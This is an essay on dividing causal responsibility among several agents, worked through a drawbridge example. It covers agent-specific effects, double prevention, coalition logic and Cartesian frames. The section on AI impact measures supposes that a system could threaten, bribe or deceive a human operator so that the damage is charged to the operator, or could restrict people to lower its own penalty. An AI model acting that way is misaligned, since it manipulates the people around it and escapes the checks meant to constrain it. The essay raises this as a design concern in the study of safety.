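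*Actual Cause-Witness Minimality* applies to a cause together with its contingency, the other actions that must be held fixed for the test to work. It requires that no smaller subset of these actions already contain a cause, with or without a contingency. The bodyguard's choice passes the test only if the assassin's choice is held fixed. The assassin's choice passes on its own, since poisoning the water, where the antidote was, would have left the victim alive. The bodyguard's choice therefore does not count as a cause under this condition.

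This definition of an actual cause starts from a but-for cause, which is a smallest set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if we had changed some and held any others in place. We then compare what each agent knew when acting with what the agent would have known in the witness scenario. The actions taken with the same information in both are the cause, and the rest of the set is the contingency. Under this definition, the cause is the first poisoning in the story with two chances and the poisoning of the wine in the story with the bodyguard.

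In the bridge case with the responding operator, the definition counts the driver's action and the operator's action each as a cause on its own. In the standby case, the first operator's holding is a cause, with the standby's inaction as the contingency, because the standby would have seen the first operator let go. This result seems better than the difference measure's score of 0.

These conclusions depend on the agents' policies. If the assassin had chosen the wine without looking, moving the antidote would have saved the victim, and the bodyguard's choice would be a but-for cause after all. The definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, although the same paper derives responsibility scores from it.

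### Effects that run through another agent

A numerical measure of the response comes from Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*. They ask how much of an action's effect on an outcome runs through the later behaviour of a chosen group of agents, whom they call the effect agents. The calculation uses three worlds:

- In the alternative world, we change the action and let everybody respond.
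- In the actual world, everything happens as it did.
- In the mixed world, we keep the original action. The effect agents do what they would have done in the alternative world, and all other agents do what they actually did.

The *counterfactual agent-specific effect* is the probability of the outcome in the mixed world minus its value in the actual world (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For the responding operator, the alternative world has no drive and no hold. In the mixed world, a truck is coming and nobody is at the lever, so the outcome has probability 0. The operator-specific effect of cancelling the drive is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, as in the last row of the table.

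An older method, path-specific effects, blocks some of the arrows in a causal diagram and measures the effect through the others. It compares only two worlds, which causes problems when agents act repeatedly. For example, suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. The clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different early recommendation might have changed the patient's condition and prompted her to step in. If we block the arrow from the treatment to the patient's condition, the clinician never sees the changed condition, so the measured effect through her is always 0. If we leave the arrow open, the method can attribute an effect to the clinician even when she never overrides anything. The mixed world avoids both problems by combining the AI's original treatment with the clinician's actions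 from a world in which the patient's condition did change.

Estimating this effect from data is difficult, because no amount of data shows what the same agent would have done on the same day in other circumstances. Suppose the operator's records show a hold on 90% of days when a truck sets off and on 20% of days when none does. These rates alone don't determine how likely it is that, on a day with a successful crossing, the operator would have held without a truck.

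Let U be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, representing all the chance factors affecting the operator that day. In one model, the operator holds with a truck if U is below 0.9 and without a truck if U is below 0.2. The operator did hold with a truck, so U was below 0.9, and the probability that the operator would have held without one is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. In a second model, the rule with a truck is the same, but the operator holds without a truck if U is above 0.8. The probability is then 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. Both models fit the records perfectly, but the operator-specific effect of cancelling the drive is about −0.78 in the first model and −0.89 in the second.

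Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Under this assumption, the values of each variable can be ranked so that, in any given circumstances, a higher U never moves the variable down the ranking. This rules out the model in which a high U makes the operator let go when there is a truck and hold when there is none. They prove that noise monotonicity, together with independent chance factors for different variables, is enough to compute the effect from data on what the agents do. They also prove that a model satisfying the assumption exists for every pattern of behaviour their framework covers, which makes the assumption convenient but means that such data can never refute it.

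One test of the measure used a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommended one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepted or overrode it. The two tried to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge the patient sooner. To give the clinician reasons to disagree, the experimenters trained the AI on a slightly wrong simulator, in which antibiotics worked too well and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) didn't work well enough. A trust parameter determined how often the clinician accepted the AI's choice.

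For each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, the researchers took 100 cases in which treatment failed and looked for single actions that, if changed, would probably have saved the patient. They kept 9,197 alternative actions whose total effect on the chance of success was at least 0.8. The average effect of the AI's actions through the clinician fell as trust rose, and reached 0 when the clinician never overrode the AI. Even then, the path-specific measure still gave the clinician a positive effect.

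Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the patient would probably have survived if the AI had kept its original treatments but the clinician had behaved as though it had recommended something else. A reviewer who saw only the total effect might wrongly conclude that the alternative recommendation was the better treatment.

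This is evidence that the measure behaves sensibly in a simulation, but it doesn't show that real clinicians account for 40% of an effect. The experimenters didn't know the true causal model of the sepsis simulator and had to choose a ranking for noise monotonicity. Five other randomly chosen sets of rankings gave similar results. The experimenters did know the true model in a separate test, where six agents moved through a network and tried to spread out evenly. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies made the influence estimates only slightly worse, but a wrong ranking could make them much worse.

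### Splitting the total effect

The partial effects of the responding operator added up to −2 instead of −1. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give a formula whose parts always add up:

total effect = effect through all agents − reverse state effect

The effect through all agents is the agent-specific effect when every agent, including the original actor, is an effect agent. The *reverse state effect* starts from the alternative world and holds everyone's later actions fixed as they are there. It measures how the outcome changes when we restore the original action's influence on the environment.

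In the bridge example, the truck doesn't drive and the operator doesn't hold in the alternative world. If the truck drives but the operator still doesn't hold, Y stays at 0, so the reverse state effect is 0. The formula gives the correct total, −1 − 0 = −1, and attributes all of it to the operator's response.

The formula first replaces the agents' responses and then the action's influence on the environment, and the changes from these two steps must add up to the total. If we reverse the order, cancelling the drive with the lever frozen changes Y by −1, and then letting the operator respond changes nothing. The total is still −1, but none of it is now attributed to the operator's response.

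When the operator holds 90% of the time for a truck and 20% of the time otherwise, cancelling the drive changes the average probability of a crossing by −0.9. The published formula assigns −0.7 to the operator's response and −0.2 to the absence of the truck. Calculating them in the opposite order assigns 0 to the response and −0.9 to the absence. The arithmetic favours neither order, so any percentage from this formula needs to include the order used.

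This affects how to read the paper's main example, a failed sepsis treatment in the same kind of simulation. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's choice of mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician given vasopressors instead, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. The formula attributes 0.374 of this (45.6%) to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) to the change in the patient's condition.

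Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI, because the agents' separate effects don't add up to their combined effect either. In 600 failed treatments, they found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. For these, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the effect through both agents by as much as 95%. They divide the environment's part among the patient's successive states, according to how much knowing each state would reduce uncertainty about the reverse state effect. In the main example, the state at step 13 accounts for almost all of the environment's part.

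They suggest using the result to adjust blame. If the clinician could foresee how the drugs would affect the patient but not how the AI would react, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. The remaining 26.5% comes through the AI's reactions. Excusing people for responses they couldn't foresee is reasonable, but the exact percentage depends on the untestable assumption about noise and the choice of order.

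An agent who acts only through other agents gets no share. In another of their experiments, a language model acts as a planner and tells two actors what to fetch and where to deliver it. The experimenters made one actor pick up a different object from the one it was told to fetch, and the planner responded by sending that actor to a different destination. The measure gives the planner a score of 0, because its instructions have no direct effect on the environment, and attributes the whole effect that runs through agents to the actor. In the bridge example, a dispatcher who radios the operator whenever a truck sets off would also score 0, even if the operator touched the lever only after a call.

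### Charging an agent for what others do

An *impact measure* penalises an AI system for its side effects. A simple version compares what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Designers who use an impact measure must choose whether to freeze the second agent's behaviour or let it respond.

Suppose a self-driving truck is penalized for the total effect of its actions. When the truck crosses a drawbridge, the operator goes to lunch and leaves the bridge locked down, which delays a boat. If the truck had stayed home, the operator would have stayed at the lever and the boat would have passed. The total effect of the drive therefore includes the delay, and the truck can lower its penalty by keeping the operator from leaving. AI researchers call a system *clingy* if its penalty gives it a reason to prevent other people's effects as well as its own.

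One proposed remedy is to hold the other person's response fixed. In the comparison, the truck stays at home but the operator behaves as though it had come, so the boat waits in both versions and the truck incurs no penalty.

This simple freeze fails when the system's action makes the other person's action possible. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to where a person can reach it, and the person smashes it. If we cancel the push but keep the person's swing, the swing hits nothing and the vase survives, so the smashing is again attributed to the robot. A refined version goes through the robot's plan turn by turn, comparing what happens if the robot makes the next move with what happens if it stops just before. When the person swings, the vase is already within reach in both cases, so the smashing isn't attributed to the robot. The refined version also counts only effects that actually occur, so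 it attributes no breakage to a robot that knocks a vase off a table and catches it.

The remedy requires a system that can identify every other agent and predict exactly what each would do. It also creates a loophole, because a truck that is never penalized for the operator's actions can threaten or deceive the operator into causing the damage. Ignoring people's responses therefore assumes that the system can't corrupt them, but if it is penalized for all their responses, it has a reason to restrict them. The equations don't distinguish an operator who goes to lunch after a crossing from one whom the truck has bribed to leave, since in both cases the operator's action depends on the truck's. To treat them differently, a designer has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

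## Whether keeping a mechanism working counts as causing the outcome

The calculations so far have treated the driver and the operator alike, as factors in the same product. Many people would object that only the driver caused the truck to cross, and that holding the lever was just a condition that made the crossing possible, like having fuel in the tank. Others hold that both are causes, and that we single out the driver because of our interests or our expectations about how people behave.

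### Causes and conditions

The best-known defence of a real difference between causes and conditions is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argue that courts and ordinary speakers pick out two sorts of event as causes, abnormal events and voluntary human acts. We blame a fire on the dropped cigarette and not on the oxygen, because oxygen is present in buildings whether or not they burn. If one person drops a cigarette in dry bracken and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger caused the forest fire. When a second person acts freely and deliberately, we normally look no further back for a cause.

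Treating the last voluntary act as the cause works well when acts follow one another, but the rule is hard to apply to an act that has to last. It seems to pick out the driver, who freely decides to use a span that is already down, yet the operator keeps choosing to hold the lever after the truck has set off, so the operator performs the last voluntary act before the crossing. In the responding-operator case, the driver even moves first. The rule also only labels an agent as the cause and can't express that one agent contributed more than another.

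J. L. Mackie's "Causes and Conditions" (1965) supports a more equal treatment. Suppose a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby. A fire could also have started in some other way. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Driving and holding both fit this description, because each is a necessary part of a combination that is enough for the crossing, and a crane could also have got the truck over.

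In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall calls this inclusive sense of "cause" egalitarian. A complete list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood, but we usually mention only the lightning because it is more noticeable. If Hall is right, calling the operator a mere condition reflects the speaker's attention more than any fact about the bridge.

*Causes versus Enabling Conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) proposes that people distinguish causes from enabling conditions by comparing cases within a "focal set", the range of cases that the context suggests. A cause is a factor that makes the outcome more frequent within that set. An enabling condition is present throughout the set, so it makes no difference there, but it does make a difference in some other set. In a plane crash, for example, a broken component is a cause and gravity is an enabling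 condition. Cheng and Novick's two experiments favoured this account over explanations based on what is normal or what would inform a listener.

As with phenylketonuria, the answer depends on which factor varies. If an operator holds the lever every day but trucks set off on only half the days, driving is the cause and holding is a condition. If a truck sets off every day but an operator holds the lever on only half the days, holding is the cause and driving is a condition.

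The account produces a number, but that number is again the average effect. The account is more useful for explaining why people overlook a perfectly reliable operator.

### Preventing what would have prevented the crossing

Even if both agents are causes, they may be causes of different kinds. If the operator let go, the bridge would open and stop the truck. By holding on, the operator prevents the opening that would have prevented the crossing. Philosophers call this *double prevention*.

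In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, but the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it. Hall reports that people disagree widely about whether the shot was a cause of the bombing.

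Ned Hall argues that calling Billy's fight a cause conflicts with three plausible principles. One is that a continuous series of events connects a cause to its effect, but no such series connects Billy's fight to Suzy's plane.

Another principle is that whether one thing causes another depends on the process itself, not on its surroundings. Suppose the enemy pilot's base was about to order him to attack the nearest target. Billy's shot then saved the mission. If the base was going to call him home instead, the shot made no difference, although the fight and Suzy's flight were the same. Similarly, if the lifting motor had burned out overnight without anyone noticing, the operator would hold the lever just as before, but the crossing would no longer depend on it.

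The last principle is that causes of causes are causes. The enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him in time for his patrol. Without the alarm, Billy would have had nobody to shoot at, and without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing. By this principle, the alarm clock would have helped to cause the bombing, which is absurd.

Hall concludes that "cause" has two meanings. *Dependence* is the relation that the but-for test detects. *Production* means helping to bring an event about through a connected process, and it obeys all three principles. In Lewis's example of the two rocks and the bottle, Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering doesn't depend on it. Billy's shot doesn't produce the bombing, which nevertheless depends on it. Hall also analyzes production, though he is much more confident of the distinction than of his analysis.

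One of his smaller examples is closer to the bridge. Heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it on fire. The June fire depends on the rain, because otherwise there would have been no forest left to burn. But the rain only kept the forest from being destroyed, much as the operator keeps the span from moving away, and did not help to produce the fire. On this view, only the driver, of the two, produces the crossing.

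The main reply is that many ordinary causes lack a connecting process too. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, points out that blowing up a dam only removes what was holding the water back, and that pulling a trigger may only release a spring. If every cause needed a connecting process, pulling such a trigger would not cause the gun to fire. Woodward also cites psychological evidence that people judge causation mainly by whether the effect occurs with and without the candidate cause, even when they know of no connecting process. The driver, like the operator, may lack a connecting process, because a driver who sets off on a downhill approach by releasing the brake also only removes an obstacle.

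Whether the operator produces the crossing can depend on the machinery, even though the equation is Y = D × H in both of the following cases. If the lever cuts the power to a lifting motor, holding it is double prevention. If the lever works a pump that presses the span down against a spring, the operator supplies the force that keeps the span in place, which looks much more like production.

In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) takes a narrower position based on timing. He argues that stopping a preventer before it has begun to prevent anything is not causation, and that the standard arguments against counting double prevention as causation apply only to such cases. The truck needs the operator just as much whether the operator holds down a closed span or lowers an open one, but the arguments apply only to holding it down. Lowering an open span for a waiting truck would end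 a prevention already under way.

Hall thinks that dependence is what matters for decisions. Suppose all you want is for your team to win. It will certainly win if you stay on the bench and will probably lose if you play. You can help produce a win only by playing, but you should obviously stay on the bench. Similarly, someone who wants to stop the truck can approach either the driver or the operator, whichever of them would have "produced" the crossing.

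Production matters more for explanation. If someone asks what led up to the crossing, the natural answer is that the driver drove. If they ask why the truck got across even though the bridge opens whenever nobody holds the lever, the answer is that the operator held it. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) argues that a theory of causation should describe the many ways in which events are bound together instead of looking for a single causal relation. That seems a sensible way to use Hall's distinction, which describes two roles. Neither role comes in degrees, so the distinction can't be used to measure how much either agent contributed.

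Hall admits that some judgments fit neither concept. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had not. The bombing then no longer depends on Billy, but we are still inclined to give him some of the credit. If an impenetrable shield protected Suzy's plane instead, we would give him almost none, although the bombing again does not depend on his shot. By analogy, the first operator would keep some credit if a standby were ready to take over, but very little if a steel pin would have held the span down anyway.

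### Sensitive and insensitive causation

Woodward proposes a different way to separate typical causes from odd ones, based on how sensitive the causal claim is. A claim is *sensitive* if it is true in the actual circumstances but would be false if those circumstances were slightly different. Whether the effect would still follow the cause under such changes matters more than whether the effect would still be absent without the cause.

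Woodward takes an example from Lewis, who writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The other candidates end up in other cities, where they marry different people and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children's eventual deaths depend on the letter, but countless small changes would have kept the letter from leading to them. Woodward notes that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused one of these deaths. Shooting someone at point-blank range is very different, because only remarkable circumstances would save the victim.

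Effects that run through another person's choices are often sensitive. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, he keeps his promise, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch only because of the promise. Woodward thinks that when we judge claims about human behaviour, we give particular weight to whether the claims would still hold if people chose differently.

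A similar concern arises about genes. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a blog post about Woodward's influence on psychology, describes a hypothetical racist society that denies education to people with dark skin, leaving them illiterate. A gene for skin colour would make a difference to literacy there, but only through how other people behave. Woodward thinks it can be misleading to say that a gene causes an outcome when its effect depends heavily on social practices that others impose.

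The responding operator is in the same position as Billy. Suppose the operator holds the lever for this truck only because the driver offered a small tip. A smaller tip or a worse mood would have left the bridge open, so the driver's effect is sensitive. If the operator holds the lever for every truck as part of the job, and would do so in almost any mood, the driver's effect is insensitive. The two cases differ in sensitivity even though the driver scores 1 on the but-for test in both.

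Woodward also suggests measuring how stable a relationship is by choosing a set of possible background conditions, weighting them, and finding the weighted share in which the relationship holds. Suppose we list ten equally weighted variations in the operator's mood and pay. If the operator would hold in eight of them, the driver's effect persists in 0.8 of the set.

The result depends on which variations we list. Woodward notes that people usually count removing something that was there, such as Billy's promise, as a smaller change than adding something new, such as a steel barrier in front of the bottle. He accepts that such judgments depend on context and human interests, but argues that people who disagree about which changes matter can still agree on what would happen under each one. A sensitivity figure is therefore meaningful as long as the list of variations is reported with it.

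The same calculation applies to the operator. If the driver would have set out in only five of ten variations in the driver's own circumstances, holding the lever would have led to a crossing in half of them. Sensitivity therefore gives the lower figure to the agent with the less dependable partner, whether that agent is acting or sustaining. If the weights are the probabilities of the different conditions, each agent's figure also equals its average effect in this model. Sensitivity adds something new only if we care how many kinds of circumstance an effect would survive, separately from how likely those circumstances are.

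### Experiments on robust causation

People seem to care about how robust an action is when they judge responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado, Woodward and colleagues, 2020) calls an action robust if it would lead to the outcome under many background conditions. The paper illustrates how robustness differs from probability with two drugs for a disease from which 20% of untreated patients recover. Drug X cures 60% of patients with either of two background conditions. Drug Y cures 100% of those with the first condition and 20% of those with the second. If the conditions are equally common, both drugs cure 60% overall, but X is more robust.

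Suppose a patient with the first condition recovers. Drug Y would have raised that patient's chances by 80 percentage points and drug X by 40. Grinfeld and colleagues nevertheless expect people to hold the doctor more responsible for the recovery if the doctor gave drug X, because the success then depended less on luck.

In the first experiment, 102 people watched animations of a player throwing a dart. The ring it hit determined whether a computer rolled one, two or three dice, and the player won if the total was at least six. This happens in 1 of 6 possible rolls with one die, 26 of 36 with two, and 206 of 216 with three. Fifty-two participants rated how responsible the player was for the result, and the other 50 rated how much the player caused it.

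Among wins with a total of exactly six, both ratings rose with the number of dice. The standardised size of the increase was 0.60 from one die to two and 0.75 from two to three. Hitting the better of two rings that earned the same number of dice made no significant difference. The pattern reversed for losses, where more dice meant less responsibility.

Extra dice also make a win more likely, so this experiment can't separate robustness from probability. The second experiment used football free kicks. Some players curved the ball around a moving wall of defenders, while others shot straight at the wall and relied on a gap opening. The two types of player had matched success rates, at about one goal in three or two in three.

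Participants who watched sample kicks assigned more responsibility to the players who curved the ball (22 people, p = 0.002). The result was weaker when participants read the success rates instead (20 people, p = 0.095), and a larger replication of that version just reached the usual significance threshold (46 people, p = 0.045). In all three experiments, participants also assigned more responsibility when the success rate was higher.

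Curving a free kick might simply look more skilful, so the third experiment, with 20 students, described job candidates preparing for an exam on one of two topics. Either a person or a computer picked the topic. Candidates who divided three days of study between both topics had a 50% chance of passing on either. Those who spent all three days on one topic had a 70% chance on that topic and 30% on the other, which also averages 50% if both topics are equally likely. With five days of study, the chances were 60% on either topic for those who studied both, and 90% and 30% for those who studied one. Participants again gave more responsibility to successful candidates whose preparation was robust, meaning that they had studied both topics. In a fourth experiment, robustness increased judgments of responsibility but not of causal strength.

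These results support Woodward's claim that sensitivity affects how people judge one another, although several of the samples were small. They also suggest that sensitivity affects how much credit people give for an outcome more than how strongly they think an action caused it. In every experiment, participants rated the person whose action led to the result. Nobody rated whoever picked the exam topic, so the findings are evidence about how people would judge a driver with an unreliable operator, but provide little evidence about how they would judge the operator.

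### Progress enablers

Computer scientists face a version of the same problem when several programs take part in a security violation. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) start from a log of the programs' actions. They first find a minimal initial part of the log that is enough to recreate the violation. They then remove *progress enablers*, which are steps that a program needed to continue but whose results didn't matter. To do this, they replace steps with dummies that return arbitrary values and let the program continue. If the violation still occurs whatever the values are, the replaced steps are not part of the cause. The cause is a smallest set of steps that passes this test.

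In one example, a user tries to log in to a server, but an attacker intercepts the message and sends back a false encryption key. The user asks three notaries whether the key is genuine, waits for all three replies, and accepts the majority answer. All three falsely confirm it, and the attacker gets into the account. Two false replies would have been enough for a majority, but the user's program would have waited forever without a third. Any one of the notaries can therefore be the progress enabler, whose reply was needed only to let the program continue. The method gives three alternative causes, each containing two notaries, the attacker, the user and the server.

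Neither being a progress enabler nor being part of the cause determines whether an agent is guilty. All three notaries gave false answers, and the user appears in all three sets despite following every rule. Datta and colleagues leave blame for a separate analysis that would also consider intention and foresight. As a start, they define a *harmless deviant* as a program that broke its instructions but contributed to the cause only through steps it was supposed to take. The server is an example, because its only violation was answering an unrelated message.

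Suppose the truck was banned from the bridge, so that crossing is a violation. Replacing the operator's action with an arbitrary value could set H to 0, which would stop the truck from crossing. Holding the lever is therefore part of the cause rather than a progress enabler. With two levers, the same reasoning gives two alternative causes: the driver with the first operator, and the driver with the second. This improves on the but-for test, which gave both operators 0, but it only lists sets of agents and doesn't measure how much each agent contributed.

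A real progress enabler at the bridge would be a clerk who has to hand the driver a ticket, whatever is printed on it, before the truck can move. The test removes the clerk from the cause because the dummy step always lets the driver continue. The test therefore doesn't account for the clerk's power to stop the truck by refusing to hand over a ticket.

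## What each agent can guarantee or prevent, alone and together

The clerk with the tickets can stop any truck, even if the clerk never does. To establish this kind of ability, we need to know each agent's options and the outcome of every combination of choices, but we don't need to know what anyone did.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and answering a fixed choice

An agent can *guarantee* an outcome if it has a strategy that brings the outcome about whatever the others do. It can *prevent* an outcome if it can guarantee that the outcome doesn't occur, and an agent that can do this alone has a veto. A weaker ability is to have a reply to every fixed choice of the others. The two definitions differ only in the order of their parts:

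- Guarantee: there is a choice of mine that produces the outcome against every choice of the others.
- Answer: for every choice of the others, there is a choice of mine that produces the outcome.

Game theorists call these α-effectivity and β-effectivity. They differ in the odd-heads game if two players choose their sides instead of flipping. The players win if exactly one coin shows heads. Whichever side the second player has settled on, the first can make them win by showing the opposite side. But neither heads nor tails wins in both cases, so the first player can't guarantee a win. Similarly, the first player can make them lose by matching any fixed choice, but can't guarantee a loss.

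If the first player sees the other coin before choosing, the single strategy "show the opposite side" always wins. Without that information, the first player can guarantee at most a 1/2 probability of winning, by flipping a fair coin. Some methods of dividing a joint effect into shares start from worst-case figures like this one.

At the bridge, the two abilities coincide because knowing the others' choices in advance wouldn't help an agent. Driving or holding a lever never makes the truck less likely to cross, so whatever the others do, an agent can do no better than to take that action if they want the truck to cross and refrain if they want to stop it.

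### Who can do what at the bridge

For now, "holding" means holding for the whole crossing.

| Case | Agents | Can guarantee the crossing | Can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Driver | no | yes |
| Basic case | Operator | no | yes |
| Basic case | Driver and operator | yes | yes |
| Two levers | Driver | no | yes |
| Two levers | One operator | no | no |
| Two levers | Both operators | no | yes |
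| Two levers | Driver and one operator | yes | yes |

With two levers, each operator scored 0 on the but-for test because neither could stop the truck alone. The table also shows what an operator adds to a *coalition*, which is any set of agents. The driver alone has only a veto, but with one operator can guarantee the outcome. The two operators together have a veto, although each has no power alone.

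If a coalition can guarantee an outcome, nobody outside it can prevent that outcome. The driver and the first operator can guarantee the crossing, so the second operator has no veto. But a coalition can't always guarantee an outcome that nobody outside it can prevent. In the odd-heads game, neither player can prevent a win or guarantee one.

The table entries for the responding operator, whose equation is H = D, depend on how we treat that equation. If the operator freely chooses to follow it, the entries are the same as in the basic case. If it is a fixed feature of the bridge, like an electric relay, the driver can guarantee the crossing by driving.

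### Abilities that change during the crossing

The table treats the crossing as a single step, which hides something about the operator. *Alternating-time temporal logic*, which the computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in its full form in 2002, expresses what coalitions can do over time. It describes a system as a set of states, in each of which every agent picks a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy assigns a move to every possible history of states.

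The central piece of notation is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Placed before a statement, it means that the agents in A have strategies that make the statement true however everyone else moves. With F for "at some point" and G for "at every point", these formulas are true of the basic case before the truck sets off:

- ⟨⟨driver, operator⟩⟩ F across
- ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩ G not across
- ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ G not across

⟨⟨driver⟩⟩ F across and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F across are both false. One minute later, with the truck on the span, the situation has changed. The driver made one decision, D, and has no more to make. The operator still has H2 and H3, and can therefore guarantee the crossing or prevent it, while the driver can do neither. A longer formula captures the operator's lasting power to withdraw:

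⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G (not across → ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ G not across)

The empty brackets mean that the rest of the formula holds whatever moves the agents make. Until the last minute, the operator can keep the truck from getting across if it isn't across already. The formula is false if we replace the operator with the driver, because the driver can't prevent the crossing once the truck sets off.

This is a real difference between an acting agent and a sustaining agent, although the but-for test scored them equally. It depends on modelling D as a single decision. A real driver can brake, and if we split D into three decisions to allow for that, the driver's veto lasts as long as the operator's and the operator can no longer guarantee anything alone. The asymmetry fits actions that nobody can take back, such as posting a letter that a courier must then carry.

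Marc Pauly's *coalition logic*, from the same period, covers one step at a time. [A] before a statement means that coalition A can guarantee that the statement is true in the next state. Describing the whole crossing takes three steps:

[driver, operator] [operator] [operator] across

Read from the left, the formula means that the pair can get the truck through the first minute, after which the operator can get it through the second, and then the third. The formula thus shows when each agent is needed. One of Pauly's principles is that two coalitions with no members in common can together guarantee everything that each could guarantee separately. This explains the rule about vetoes. If one coalition could guarantee the crossing and the agents outside it could prevent it, all of them together could make the truck both cross and not cross, which is impossible.

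### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, describes ability without any reference to time. A Cartesian frame is a table with one row for each option of the agent and one column for each option of the environment, which includes all other agents. Each cell contains the possible world that results. This is the driver's frame in the basic case:

| | Operator holds | Operator lets go |
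|---|---|---|
| **Driver drives** | truck crosses | truck backs off |
| **Driver stays** | no truck, span closed | no truck, span open |

An event is a set of worlds. The agent can *ensure* an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside it. An event is *controllable* if the agent can do both. In symbols, where A is the set of rows, E the set of columns and a·e the world in row a and column e:

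S is ensurable if there is an a in A such that, for all e in E, a·e is in S

The crossing is a set containing one world. No row fits inside that set, so the driver can't ensure the crossing. The second row is entirely outside the set, so the driver can prevent the crossing. The event "the truck sets off" contains both worlds in the first row and neither in the second, so the driver controls whether the truck sets off.

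If we treat the driver and the operator as one agent, this team has four options, one for each pair of choices. Nothing is left for the environment to determine, so the team's frame has four rows and one column. Four worlds can form 16 different sets. The team controls 14 of them, including the crossing, and the only exceptions are the empty set and the set of all four worlds. The driver alone controls two of these 14, "the truck sets off" and "the truck stays put". The operator alone also controls two, "the span stays closed" and "the span opens". Neither member alone controls the other ten.

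*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the tensor, an operation that merges two agents into one that can do anything they could do as a team. The tensor uses only the agents' two separate frames and includes every behaviour of the environment consistent with both. When all four worlds are distinct, it gives the team's frame just described.

But suppose we record only whether the truck crosses. The driver's frame then has a column in which nothing the driver chooses gets the truck across, and the operator's frame has a similar column. Neither frame shows that the other agent's choice is blocking the crossing, since a broken bridge would look the same. The tensor therefore keeps a column in which the truck never crosses, and the merged agent can't ensure the crossing. To credit a team with what its members can do together, the model has to show which obstacles come from the members.

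*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents by giving each agent its own actions and its own ensurable and preventable events. It adds *manageability*, an agent's ability to ensure something provided that the others behave in particular ways with a given level of certainty. If the operator has a 0.729 probability of holding for all three minutes, the driver can't ensure the crossing. On a natural reading of the definition, the driver can manage the crossing if the required level of certainty is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8.

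### Power that depends on other people's help

An agent can guarantee an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about whatever everyone else does. If power requires such a guarantee, hardly anyone has power over anything. Abizadeh (2025) points out in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* that even the power to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to stop you. Does the driver have power over the crossing if the operator will in fact hold the lever?

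*Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman, 1972) connects power with getting what one wants. Roughly, a person has power over whether something happens when it would happen if they wanted it to and would not happen if they wanted it not to. Like Garrabrant's notion of control, this test has one condition for the outcome and one against it. But Goldman's test depends on how other people would actually behave, rather than on the worst they could do.

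The driver passes Goldman's test if the operator is reliable, and the operator passes it if a truck is on its way. Two agents can't both control the same event in Garrabrant's sense, because then one could ensure it while the other prevented it, but both can have power over it in Goldman's sense, because his test changes one person's wants at a time. If the driver wanted to cross and the operator wanted to stop the truck, the truck would not cross.

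In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) defines an agent's social power as its capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. With two levers, the driver has the power to cross with the first operator's assistance and despite the second operator's resistance. The coalition table lists this as something the driver and one operator can guarantee together, but Abizadeh attributes the power to the driver.

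He calls the capacity to bring about outcomes with others' assistance *power-with*. People can exercise it through joint intentional action or through strategic or non-strategic coordination, so the driver and the operator don't need to have agreed on a plan.

Power-with also covers agents who have neither a veto nor a guarantee. In one of Abizadeh's cases, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. Any two of them are strong enough to do it but one alone is not, so no single assassin can guarantee the killing or prevent it if the other two push. Abizadeh still attributes some power to each, because each is a necessary member of a pair that is strong enough. Similarly, an operator with one of two levers is a necessary member of the pair formed with the driver.

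Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that the definition makes all of an agent's power social. If both groups can be empty, lifting a cup in an empty house seems to count as social power. Kolodny proposes to drop resistance from the definition and to require that what the agent does with some people's help affects others. The driver would then have social power if, for example, the crossing held up a boat.

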